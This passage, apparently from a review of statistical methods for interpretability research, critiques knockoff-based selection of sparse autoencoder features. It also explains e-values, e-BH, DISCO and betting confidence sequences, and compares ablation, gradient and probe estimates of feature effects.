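Enkhbayar offers two further pieces of evidence that the selected features are genuine. The first is a classifier that labelled 77.4% of the sentences correctly. It was trained on those same sentences, so the figure includes whatever noise it fitted. How much noise it could fit depends on the number of features, and Enkhbayar writes in one place that the classifier used the 129 selected features and in another that it used all 512 features with their knockoffs. If the labels were coin tosses, an ordinary least-squares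 fit with 1,024 columns would reproduce about 72% of 4,096 labels, while a fit with 129 columns would reproduce about 57%. The penalty in Enkhbayar's regression would lower both figures, but using the same labels to choose the 129 features would raise the 57%. Measuring accuracy on new reviews would have avoided this problem.

The other evidence is the separation between selected and rejected features. The average W among selected features was 0.363, which is 5.4 times the average magnitude of W among rejected ones. Enkhbayar calls this a signal-to-noise ratio and also reports a Cohen's d of 1.79, which is the difference between the two groups' averages in units of standard deviation. But the selected features are by definition those with the highest W, so the two groups would differ even if every feature were noise. If we draw 512 random numbers from a normal distribution and select the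 top 129, the same ratio is about 2 and the same formula gives a Cohen's d of about 2.7. The reported d is lower than that, so it is not evidence of signal. The ratio of 5.4 is higher than 2, but the ratio expected from noise depends on the distribution of W, which may not be normal.

The paper also overinterprets the most negative W values, describing those features as actively misleading because their knockoffs got larger coefficients than they did. Half of all null features should have a negative W, and some of those values will be large in magnitude by chance. The rule uses the negative values to estimate the number of false selections, and they do not identify a special kind of bad feature.

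### The features that did not pass

Failing to reject the null hypothesis for 383 features does not prove that they are noise, so the claim that 75% of the features are noise does not follow. Enkhbayar's results suggest that the share is lower. Of the 512 values of W, 332 were positive, so at most 180 were negative. If the knockoffs are valid, null features should have negative values about as often as positive ones, so at most about 180 of the positive values should come from null features. That leaves at least 150 informative features, give or take about 20, compared with about 117 expected among the 129 selected. The true number could be much higher, because an informative feature can also have a negative W if the test has little power.

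Enkhbayar's test is likely to have low power because it uses the equicorrelated construction, which applies the same s to every feature. Candès and colleagues warn that with many features the largest permissible s tends to be tiny, so the knockoffs are nearly indistinguishable from the originals and the test detects very little.

Spector and Janson (2020), in *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability*, found a further problem with constructions that make each feature's correlation with its knockoff as small as possible. They studied Gaussian features in which every pair has the same correlation, of at least 0.5. A feature and its knockoff then add up to the same total for every feature, so

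X₁ − X₂ = X̃₂ − X̃₁

If the label depends on the difference between two features, a model can predict it equally well from their knockoffs, and the signs of W become uninformative. Spector and Janson prove that power tends to zero in this setting for almost any choice of W, even though the features affect the label. They propose knockoffs from which the real features are harder to reconstruct. In their simulations with correlated features, these knockoffs often gave much higher power.

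Enkhbayar's description of the selected features as "genuine computational patterns" is also too strong. The labels record people's judgements of the reviews, not anything Pythia did, so even a perfect test would show only that a feature carries information about sentiment. It would not show that the feature affects the model's output.

### Missing and duplicate features

Whether a feature is null depends on which other features are in the analysis. Enkhbayar's test conditions on 511 others and leaves out the remaining 32,256. Suppose one of the omitted features activates on the word "masterpiece", while one of the 512 activates on superlatives in general. The superlatives feature might pass only because it is correlated with the omitted one, and including the "masterpiece" feature could make it null. Adding a feature can also make a null feature non-null, as in the example where a label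 depends on exactly one of two features being active. If the analysis omits either feature, the other looks useless.

Such omissions are likely here because ranking features by average activation favours those active on many sentences. Seven of the ten features with the highest W were active on more than half of the reviews. A feature for a rare but decisive word of praise would probably not have been a candidate.

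Duplicates create the opposite problem. If two features have identical activations, each adds nothing once we know the other, so both are null, even if each predicts the label perfectly. Candès and colleagues give a less obvious case, in which a third feature is exactly the difference between two others. Any two of the three determine the remaining one, so all three are null. If we add a little noise to the third feature, the two features that the label depends on become informative again, and only the third is null.

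Near-duplicate features, which are common in SAEs, are not null if each contains a little information that the other lacks, but in practice the test can hardly detect them. With the equicorrelated construction, they also weaken the test for every other feature. If all features have a variance of 1 and just two of them have a correlation of 0.99, s is at most 0.02 for every feature, so all 512 features have a correlation of at least 0.98 with their own knockoffs.

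Differences in scale between features have a similar effect. Enkhbayar's published algorithm centres the activations but does not rescale them, and s cannot exceed twice the smallest feature variance. A feature with ten times the smallest variance therefore has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its knockoff.

The share of features that pass is a poor measure of how much an SAE has learned about sentiment, because some features are duplicates. A larger SAE might split one feature for praise into five overlapping ones, none of which adds much to the other four. Fewer features might then pass, even though the language model is the same and the SAE as a whole carries just as much information about the reviews.

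One remedy is to group similar features and test whether each group helps to predict the label given the other groups. For future work, Enkhbayar suggests a version of this that selects groups first and then looks for individual features within them. The features for "sorry", "we regret" and apologies in general could then pass the test as one group, though the finding would be about the group rather than feature 4217 specifically. Reporting marginal results as well would help, because a feature that is strongly associated with the label on its own but fails the knockoff test is more likely to be redundant, or hard to tell from its knockoff copy, than to be noise.

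## E-values and testing that can stop at any time

Knockoffs and the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) rule both assume that the researcher has finished collecting data, but people often look at results as they arrive and stop when they like what they see. The temptation to stop early is strong in ablation experiments, where every extra prompt requires more runs of the model.

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the sample size does not depend on the results. Suppose a researcher ablates feature 4217 on 100 prompts and tests, at the 5% level, whether the average probability of an apology has changed. If the result isn't significant, the researcher adds another 100 prompts and tests again. If the ablation makes no difference on average, the chance that at least one of the first ten tests is significant is about 19%. After 20 tests it is about 25%, and if the researcher can keep adding prompts without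 limit, a significant result is eventually certain.

With a Bonferroni correction, the researcher could plan ten tests and run each at the 0.5% level, but this leaves no room for an eleventh test, or for a second team that reads the result and wants to continue the experiment. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2025) link much of the reproducibility crisis in science to the misuse of p-values in such situations, and recommend e-values as one remedy.

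### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Unlike p-values, e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis when they are large.

We can think of an e-value as the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis. For each prompt, imagine that the researcher ablates feature 4217 and, separately, a randomly chosen control feature, then records which ablation lowers the probability of an apology more. The null hypothesis is that feature 4217 wins on any prompt with a probability of at most 50%. The gambler stakes half of the current money on feature 4217 at even odds, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected multiplier is at most

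0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

After nine wins and one loss, the gambler has $19.20. Another win brings the total to $28.80.

The running total is an e-process. Its value is an e-value whenever the researcher stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far. To test at level α, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the e-process reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% test. This works because no stopping rule can give the gambler an expected total above $1 in a fair or unfavourable game. The chance of reaching $20 in such a game is therefore at most 5%, since otherwise stopping at $20 would give an expected total above 0.05 × $20 = $1.

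The size of the stake affects power but not validity. If feature 4217 really wins on 80% of prompts, staking half the money each time typically reaches $20 after about 16 prompts. If it wins on 55%, the same stake usually loses money in the long run, even though the null hypothesis is false. Staking a tenth makes the money grow, but it typically takes about 600 prompts to reach $20.

Multiplying e-values is valid if each new one has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever the earlier results were. The gambler may therefore change the stake after seeing earlier prompts, but not after seeing the outcome of the current one. Each e-value in the product must also come from new data. For example, if an e-value is 2 or 0 with equal probability under the null, multiplying it by itself gives 4 or 0, with an expected value of 2, so the product is not an e-value. Averaging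 e-values is always valid, even when they come from the same prompts.

This makes it easy to continue someone else's experiment. If one team gets an e-value of 3 and a second team gets 8 from new prompts, the combined e-value is 3 × 8 = 24. Wang and Ramdas point out that a p-value of 0.1 is much harder to reuse, since the second team may have run its study only because the first looked promising. However, if the first e-value is zero, the combined e-value stays zero regardless of later evidence.

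### The e-BH rule

When a researcher tests K claims, each with its own e-value, Wang and Ramdas's e-BH rule works as follows:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which the kth largest e-value is at least K/(αk).
3. Accept the claims with the k largest e-values.

The e-BH procedure runs BH on the reciprocals of the e-values. Unlike BH on ordinary p-values, it controls the FDR under any dependence between the tests without the Benjamini–Yekutieli factor.

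The proof is short. Let R be the number of accepted claims. Every accepted claim has an e-value e of at least K/(αR), which rearranges to

1/R ≤ αe/K

The FDP is the sum of 1/R over the accepted claims that are false. It is therefore at most the sum of αe/K over those claims, and adding the false claims that the rule did not accept can only make this sum larger, because e-values are never negative. If K₀ of the K claims are false, and the e-value of each has an expected value of at most 1, then

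FDR ≤ αK₀/K ≤ α

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms are dependent. It therefore doesn't matter if the researcher tests every feature on the same prompts, or if the SAE contains near-copies of some features.

The proof requires only that every e-value on the accepted list is at least K/(αR). A researcher can choose any such list after seeing the results, such as one containing only features for abstract ideas. Small mistakes in the e-values have a limited effect. If a faulty assumption gives the e-values of false claims an expected value of 1.2, the bound on the FDR rises from 0.05 to 0.06.

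For 89 candidate features and α = 0.05, K/α is 1,780. The more claims the rule accepts, the lower the threshold:

| Number accepted | Smallest e-value allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,780 |
| 2 | 890 |
| 6 | 297 |
| 10 | 178 |
| 89 | 20 |

A list of six therefore requires each of the six e-values to be at least about 297. Reaching that threshold can take relatively few prompts, because e-processes can grow exponentially. In the example where feature 4217 wins on 80% of prompts, the e-process typically reaches 20 after about 16 prompts, 297 after about 31, and 1,780 after about 40.

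If a researcher already has p-values, converting them to e-values is usually a poor bargain. One standard conversion is

e = κp^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and an e-value of 297 requires a p-value of about 0.000003. Even the best possible κ would require about 0.00014. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction also allows any dependence, and it would accept six of the 89 features if their p-values were at most 0.00066. E-values are more useful when researchers build them directly from the experiment, or when they want to be free to stop at any time.

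### Ablating 89 features

Khera combines these methods to test whether a model needs particular SAE features to perform a task. For each candidate feature, the method builds an e-process from paired runs of the model with and without ablation, then applies e-BH to all the candidates.

In a synthetic task where the correct answers were known, the FDP was zero for all ten random seeds, against a target FDR of 0.05. The method found features in proportion to their causal effects, so it was more likely to miss those with small effects. Zero false discoveries is consistent with the guarantee, but also suggests the test is cautious and could have accepted more true features without exceeding the target.

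Khera then tested 89 features of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. In this task, the model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the market, and Tom handed the bag to" and should continue with "Anna". Six features passed at the 0.05 level, and five of them already had published interpretations that fit the structure of the task. This is encouraging, but the evidence would be stronger if few of the 83 features that failed had such interpretations.

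Model-X knockoffs with a Gaussian fit, which Enkhbayar used for film reviews, selected none of the 89. The two methods have different null hypotheses, so this result does not show that ablation is more powerful. Knockoffs test whether a feature adds information about the label beyond the other features, while ablation tests whether the model's output depends on the feature. If two features have nearly identical activations, knockoffs can hardly detect either, but ablating one may still change the output. The knockoff rule at this level must also select at least 20 features or none, which may have contributed to the empty result.

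### Claims that a language model invents

Khera's method starts with a fixed list of candidates. An agent that explores a model may not know in advance how many claims it will test, and e-BH requires that number. Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed DISCO to address this problem. It tests claims about a model's behaviour, such as that a model writes longer recipes for a certain dish in French than in English, rather than claims about features inside the model.

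They first measured how often existing discovery methods are wrong. The simplest method is to ask the target model to describe its own behaviour. In others, a language model sends the target a range of prompts and proposes patterns, and the most elaborate uses an investigator agent that keeps a research log. None of these methods included a statistical test. The tasks concerned recipe length, hedging words, the colours of cats in generated images, whether generated people are right-handed, and whether an image model can draw reflections correctly.

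Such tasks have no list of correct answers, so Madras and colleagues retested each discovery with 100 new queries and counted it as true if the new p-value was at most 0.05. They estimated the FDR mainly from the number of p-values above 0.5. The p-values of false claims are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of them should be above 0.5, and doubling the number above 0.5 estimates how many claims are false. By this measure, the methods had FDRs of 0.4 to 0.95, and single combinations of method and task ranged from 0.08 to 1.

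Madras and colleagues reserved half of the queries for testing, converted the resulting p-values to e-values, and applied e-BH. Adding this step brought the FDR down to around the target of 0.1, but yielded 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same total number of queries. Some methods still exceeded the target on image tasks. Self-report, for example, had an estimated FDR of 0.29 on right-handedness. Madras and colleagues suggest that some of the claims were too loosely worded to test properly.

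Part of the lost power may come from having to fix the number of claims in advance. If a researcher allows for 40 claims but tests only ten, the e-BH threshold is four times as high as it would be if they had allowed for only ten.

Setting K to the number of claims actually tested is not safe. Suppose an agent tests false claims one at a time and stops at its first success. For the kth claim, it uses a valid e-value that equals 20k with probability 1/(20k) and 0 otherwise. If the kth test is the first success, the agent has tested k claims, and e-BH at 0.05 requires an e-value of k/0.05 = 20k, so the claim passes. Over ten claims, the chance of a false discovery is about 14%, nearly three times the target. The proof fails because K is no longer a constant, and here it is small exactly when a false claim happens to get a large e-value early.

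DISCO prevents this by restricting what the agent sees and how long it can pursue a claim:

1. A language model selects a claim, either a new one or one it has already tested.
2. DISCO sends a batch of new queries to the target model and calculates a p-value from the outputs.
3. It converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies the claim's running total by it.
4. It freezes the claim if the total reaches an upper limit, or after a fixed number of batches. In the main experiments, the limits were 50 and three batches.
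5. When the queries run out, it applies e-BH using the number of claims actually tested.

When choosing what to test next, the language model may see only which broad range each running total falls in, not the total itself or the target's outputs. The number of claims can then depend on the ranges, but not on where a false claim's total happens to fall within its range. The method also assumes that the distribution of p-values for false claims is known and that the target's output depends only on the current query. A model with fixed weights and no memory between queries satisfies the last assumption.

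Under these conditions, Madras and colleagues prove that

FDR ≤ αA + MH

where M is the largest number of claims that DISCO could test and H is the probability that a false claim reaches the upper limit. A is the largest expected total, over the permitted numbers of batches, for a false claim that stays below the limit. It is less than 1 because it leaves out the luckiest cases. H has to be very small, since M multiplies it. The general bound for an e-process with a limit of 50 is 1/50, which would make MH as high as 0.8 for 40 claims. Restricting each claim to three batches makes H much smaller.

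The experiments with language and image models used a second version of the guarantee, which Madras and colleagues calculate after each run. It keeps the FDR at or below 0.1 as long as no false claim has reached the upper limit. The estimated bound on the probability that a false claim reaches the limit averaged about 3%, so the overall FDR could be as high as about 0.13.

The table gives the average number of true discoveries per run, followed by the estimated FDR. "Fixed maximum" is a search similar to DISCO's, but it runs e-BH with the largest number of claims the budget allows. "No correction" accepts any claim whose running total exceeds 10.

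| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.0 / 0.27 | 3.5 / 0.53 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 / 0.02 | 2.4 / 0.10 |
| Fixed maximum | 4.4 / 0.01 | 4.1 / 0.00 |
| DISCO | 7.1 / 0.00 | 6.9 / 0.01 |
| No correction | 7.9 / 0.01 | 5.9 / 0.01 |

Averaged over two versions, DISCO made over 60% more true discoveries than the search with a fixed maximum. On the text tasks, the version that showed the language model only broad ranges made 8.9 true discoveries. The version that showed it exact totals and details of the outputs made 5.3, because its guarantee carries a penalty for the extra information. On the reflection task, DISCO made only about one true discovery per run.

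The last row of the table is surprising because accepting claims without a correction does not control the FDR. The likely explanation is that most of the claims the language model selected for testing were true, which left few opportunities for false discoveries. In a synthetic experiment where true patterns were rare, the uncorrected method exceeded its target FDR, while DISCO did not.

These counts do not measure whether the discoveries are interesting or different from one another. Madras and colleagues also warn that a claim may hold only for prompts generated the same way. They leave open how to control the FDR when an agent reuses data or rewords a claim after seeing the results. Such rewording is routine for agents that revise feature explanations, so DISCO's guarantee would not cover them without further work.

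### Testing concepts by betting

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, rank accepted claims by importance according to how quickly a gambler wins. They test whether an image classifier's predictions depend on concepts a user has chosen, for example, whether its score for "dog" depends on "tail" or "stick". Each concept is a direction in the classifier's internal representation of an image, usually obtained from a model trained on both images and text.

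They test three null hypotheses:

- The prediction is independent of the concept across all images.
- The prediction is independent of the concept once the other concepts are known.
- For one particular image, adding the concept to a set of known concepts does not change the distribution of predictions.

The second is similar to the null hypothesis for knockoffs, but it concerns the classifier's prediction rather than the true label.

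To test the first null hypothesis, Teneggi and Sulam take two images at a time and swap their concept values, which breaks any link between concept and prediction. The gambler bets that a formula learned from earlier images will give a higher value to the real pairs than to the swapped ones. If there is no link, real and swapped pairs have the same distribution, so the game is fair. For the second null hypothesis, they replace the concept's value with a random one drawn from its distribution given the other concepts. As with knockoffs, the guarantee depends on estimating that distribution accurately, which is easier for about 20 concepts than for thousands of features.

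The gambler tends to win faster when the dependence is stronger, so concepts that pass sooner rank higher. Teneggi and Sulam acknowledge that they have no statistical guarantee for this ranking. The ranking also depends on the betting formula. In one synthetic experiment, a linear formula never detected a conditional dependence, however strong the researchers made it. A concept that fails the test may therefore be important in a way the formula cannot detect.

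To control the FDR, the procedure accepts concepts one at a time. With 20 concepts and α = 0.05, the first concept's e-value must reach 400, the second 200, the third 133, and so on. This is valid but stricter than e-BH. If two e-values stop at 300 and the others stay near 1, the procedure accepts neither concept, because no e-value has reached 400. The e-BH rule accepts both, because each e-value needs to reach only 200 when two concepts are accepted.

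### Confidence sequences for interventions

Rejecting the null hypothesis of no effect does not show how large the effect is. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses betting to estimate the size of an effect and still allows stopping at any time. The method applies to any score between 0 and 1 that researchers average over a stated set of inputs and interventions.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true average at one sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average. A researcher can therefore check after every run and stop when the interval is narrow enough or lies entirely above a required minimum.

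One way to build a confidence sequence is to widen the standard interval to allow for repeated checking. With 2,000 runs, a standard interval that assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1 has a margin of 0.030 on each side, compared with 0.070 for the version that allows checking after every run.

Betting gives much narrower intervals if the scores vary little. For every possible average m, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the true average is m. After n runs with scores Y₁ to Yₙ, the gambler has

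(1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

where each λ is a stake chosen from earlier scores. The 95% interval contains every m for which the gambler has less than $20.

Asiaee tested this on groups of attention heads that researchers had identified as important for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Asiaee ran the model on an altered prompt, restored the heads' activations from the original prompt, and measured how much of the original performance returned. Restoring one group of 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the performance on average. Betting needed 102 runs to establish that the true average was at least 90%, while the simpler sequence needed 1,875. With 2,000 runs, the margin from betting was about 0.005.

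Asiaee's method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures. Weighting the results corrects for this, so the average still refers to the original set of interventions. But in one test on a digit classifier, this sampling needed 131 runs to establish a result that ordinary random sampling established in 64. It was more useful for finding failures than for confirming high scores.

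In simulations with repeated checking and 500 trials per setting, the proportion of betting sequences that contained the true average throughout ranged from 0.930 to 1.000. Asiaee describes this as always at or above the intended level. If that level was 95%, as in the main experiments, 0.930 is slightly below it, by about twice the sampling error.

The result also depends heavily on which interventions the researcher chooses. In the digit classifier, Asiaee reduced a layer of 512 units to the 256 whose activations varied most. The test then swapped some of the remaining units' activations with those from another image and checked whether the full and reduced networks still gave the same answer. The networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

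## Testing an explanation by intervening on the feature

Asiaee's results for the digit classifier depended heavily on how the units were changed, and researchers face the same choice with SAE features. To intervene on a feature, a researcher changes its activation while the model is running. If the feature has activation z and direction d on some token, the researcher replaces the model's activations h with

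h′ = h + (v − z)d

where v is the feature's new value. The later layers then run on h′, and the researcher compares the output with that of an unedited run. Adding only the difference (v − z)d, instead of replacing h with the SAE's approximation of it, keeps the SAE's own errors out of the comparison.

Ablation, patching and steering differ in how they set v. Zero ablation sets v to 0, which removes the feature's contribution. Mean ablation sets v to the feature's average activation, and resample ablation draws it from the feature's activations on other text. Patching takes v from a run on another chosen prompt, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-2 XL neurons. Steering raises or lowers the activation by an amount the researcher chooses. Ablation tests whether the feature contributes to what the model normally does, while steering a feature upwards tests whether extra activation can produce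 a behaviour.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that zero is usually hard to justify as a replacement value, but is reasonable for SAE features because their default value is 0. Mean ablation slightly activates rare features on every token where they are normally inactive. One version of resampling in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by inserting nonzero values only where the feature is already active. Steering also requires choosing a strength, and a researcher who tries several strengths has several chances to find an effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses ablation because it has no strength to tune.

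### Two features, one cause

Suppose feature 4217 and a feature for formal greetings are both active on ten emails and both inactive on ten others. The output is a score for how likely the model is to apologise in its reply, and this score depends only on the greetings feature.

| Emails | Feature 4217 | Greetings feature | Score | Score after ablating 4217 | Score after ablating greetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
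| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both features separate the high scores from the low ones perfectly, so a permutation test gives each a p-value of 1/184,756, and BH at 0.05 accepts both. Neither is a false discovery, because both features are associated with the score. But only one of them causes the score, and more emails like these would only make the p-values smaller.

Emails that activate only one of the two features would reveal the difference, and conditional tests such as knockoffs need some such emails. The same confusion can still arise with anything the analysis leaves out, such as a feature dropped before testing or part of the activations that the SAE doesn't capture.

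### What ordinary prompts cannot reveal

Let a be the activation of feature 4217 and g that of the greetings feature. The true formula for the score is 2g, but 2a fits the emails equally well, and so does

F = ta + (2 − t)g

for any number t, because a and g are equal on every email. Ablating feature 4217 lowers F by t wherever the feature is active. The data are therefore compatible with an effect of 0, 2 or a million.

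Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this, which lies behind their example about Turkey. Let Δ(h) be the edit that an intervention makes to the activations h. The gradient ∇F(h) lists how fast the output changes as each activation changes, so for small edits the average effect of the intervention is approximately

α = E[Δ(h) · ∇F(h)]

The proof uses the term introduced with that example, ζ·(h − h₁), which is zero at every observed activation. Adding it to F leaves the observed outputs unchanged, but the effect becomes

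α + Δ̄ · ζ

where Δ̄ is the average edit. Unless Δ̄ is a combination of differences between observed activations, some choice of ζ will give the effect any size and either sign. In plain terms, watching a model process ordinary text does not reveal what it will do when someone moves its activations in a direction in which ordinary text never moves them.

The theorem is about what the data could logically rule out, so it does not show how badly correlations mislead in practice. It allows F to be almost any smooth function. It also would not apply if the activations varied in every direction, as they might in a large, varied corpus. In Guo and colleagues' data, over 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. This is partly because they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most 11 prompts in a group.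 The activations from 11 prompts can vary in at most ten directions, while the models' activations have 768 to 4,096 dimensions per token.

Correlations can mislead even when the theorem does not apply. A natural way to predict an intervention's effect from ordinary data is a linear probe: fit a straight line to the output as a function of the feature's activation, then multiply the slope by the size of the edit. Guo and colleagues show that the difference between this prediction and α has exactly three sources:

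- *Omitted variables.* The line credits the feature with the effects of whatever varies alongside it. In the email example, the slope for feature 4217 is 2, although its effect is 0.
- *Curvature.* If the output is x³ and the observed activations are −1 and 1, the line has a slope of 1, but the output's rate of change at both points is 3.
- *Uneven edits.* An ablation removes more where the feature is stronger, and the output may also be more sensitive there.

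Their example of an uneven edit also shows a weakness of α. The output is x²/4, and the activation is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half. Ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on the prompts with an activation of 2, so the average change is −0.5. The probe predicts this correctly, but α is −1. α relies on the gradient, which describes small edits, and an ablation may not be small.

### Gradients against probes

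To test which prediction works better in real models, Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE for each. The 11 tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts using a statistical measure of association, and applied BH at 0.05 within each task. This gave 799 feature–task pairs.

They then ablated one feature at a time on prompts not used for selection and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. The gradient prediction for each prompt is Δ(h) · ∇F(h). The probe prediction comes from a line fitted to the projection of the last token's activations onto the feature's direction. For each prediction, the table shows how often the sign was right when the ablation changed the output. It also shows the average absolute error, in standard deviations of the log-probability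 within a task.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's figures are below the 50% expected from coin tosses because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as a miss, and the probe, which uses only the last token, predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive there. Among the 331 pairs for which both the probe and α gave a non-negligible effect, the two had the same sign in 217, or about two thirds, which is better than chance but still poor. Probes fitted to averages over all the tokens in a prompt rarely predicted zero, but their sign was still opposite to that of α for 16% to 54% of pairs, depending on the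 model and the kind of average.

The gradient prediction can also be inaccurate when steering is strong. When Guo and colleagues steered the selected features by five times their highest observed activation, the prediction was off by more than half its own size for 65% to 74% of the features, depending on the model. The effects of steering at such strengths therefore need to be tested directly.

Gradients are most useful for choosing what to test. A single backward pass gives the gradient for a prompt, which a researcher can use to calculate predictions for every feature in the SAE. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues used gradients to choose sets of up to ten features, then ablated each set on held-out prompts. These sets had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 cases. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the original measure of association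 in 23 cases, but the average advantage over that measure was not statistically clear.

### From enrichment to ablation

For *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, researchers measured how often features with strong associations also pass a causal test. They trained one SAE at each of two layers in Pythia-160M (4 and 8) and in Pythia-410M (8 and 16). Of 1,200 text sequences, they used 60% to train the SAEs, 20% to assign a concept to each feature, and 20% for ablation. A concept here is just a particular next token, and the measure of association is its enrichment:

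enrichment = P(the token comes next | the feature is active) / P(the token comes next)

If "delay" comes next at 0.1% of all positions but at 2% of the positions where a feature is active, its enrichment is 20. The test accepts a feature if its enrichment is above 4.

The researchers first checked this test on 16 null features, four in each setting: a random direction, the direction of the most enriched feature with its coordinates shuffled, the same direction with noise added, and the least active feature, excluding those that were never active. The test rejected all 16, but this was easy because none had an enrichment above 1.2. Adding noise alone had cut enrichment from at least 137 to at most 1.2, which removed almost all of the original feature's association. The researchers concede that these null features are a weak check of the test.

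The researchers then took the 150 most enriched features in each setting and ablated them one at a time. Let ΔL_C be the increase in the model's prediction error where the concept comes next, and ΔL_other the increase everywhere else. The statistic is

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / (standard error of the difference)

A feature passed if S was above 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive, meaning that ablating it harmed predictions of its own concept more than other predictions. Each feature had three control features from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but had different top concepts. The researchers tested each control on the original feature's concept.

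Of the 405 features that the researchers could test and match with controls, 183 (45%) passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The 0.5% comes from a majority rule over each feature's three controls. With a single control per feature, the rate was 2%, close to the 2.5% that a threshold of 1.96 should produce by chance. At a 2.5% rate, about ten of the 405 features would pass even if none had a specific effect, so most of the 183 passes are probably real, although the researchers did not correct for multiple testing.

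The 0.45 excludes another 191 features whose concepts were too rare in the final split to test. Counting them as failures lowers it to 0.31. Of the 191, 118 shared one token, the "send" in "Townsend", which had come up 140 times in a single article and never appeared in the final split. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance but changed several parts of it after a first run, including the data split and the ablation method. The first run had already shown a large gap, 0.46 against 0.07, so the later changes did not create the gap.

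A very strong association was only slightly better evidence of an effect than a strong one. Among the ten most enriched features in each setting, 55% passed.

### When an ablation finds nothing

More than half of the enriched features failed the ablation test, but the test may have been too weak to detect some features' effects on their concepts. To check, the researchers used positive controls, which are interventions that should have an effect. For each concept, they calculated the direction that raises the token's output score fastest and removed that direction from the model's activations.

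| Setting | Enriched features that passed | Positive controls that passed | Positive controls with the wrong relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The last column gives the share of positive controls that harmed other predictions more than predictions of the concept. At layer 8 of Pythia-410M, that share was 93%. The test can't have been useless there, because 42% of the enriched features passed it, so the controls were probably at fault. The researchers relied on positive controls only for Pythia-160M, where 90% of the controls and 40% of the enriched features passed.

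If the test misses one real effect in ten, about 44% of the enriched Pythia-160M features have a specific effect. The true share could be higher, because the researchers built the positive controls to affect the concept as directly as possible. An ordinary feature probably has a weaker effect, which the test would miss more often.

When the researchers instead activated the 405 features where they were normally inactive, 65% helped the model predict their concept, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. Counting features that passed either test raises the pass rate from 45% to 70%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the higher one gives each feature two chances to pass and the second intervention had no matched controls.

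Redundancy can also hide an effect. In the small network with two copies of its input, removing either copy changed nothing because the other was enough. Mueller argues that methods that change one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. For the same reason, *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that activations may play a causal role even if intervening on them leaves a model's behaviour unchanged. If an SAE has split apologies among several features, ablating feature 4217 alone may have no effect.

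*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this problem can be in indirect object identification, the task on which Khera tested GPT-2 small. Three attention heads help write the correct name. The model scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the other name, and ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

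Gradients do not solve this problem. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can be identical to an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. Their remedy is to ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components, and calculate

growth = (effect with the main components removed) − (effect in the intact model)

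Ranking 141 heads by growth separated the eight known backup heads from the rest with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads damaged the model by a similar amount, but the AUROC fell to about 0.40. Growth therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

This method must start from a known set of main components. Without one, a researcher with 10,000 features would have to search almost 50 million pairs, and many redundant groups contain more than two features. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also questions whether such heads are really dormant, arguing that components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already counteracting the ablated ones in the unedited model. Either way, ablating one component at a time can understate its contribution.

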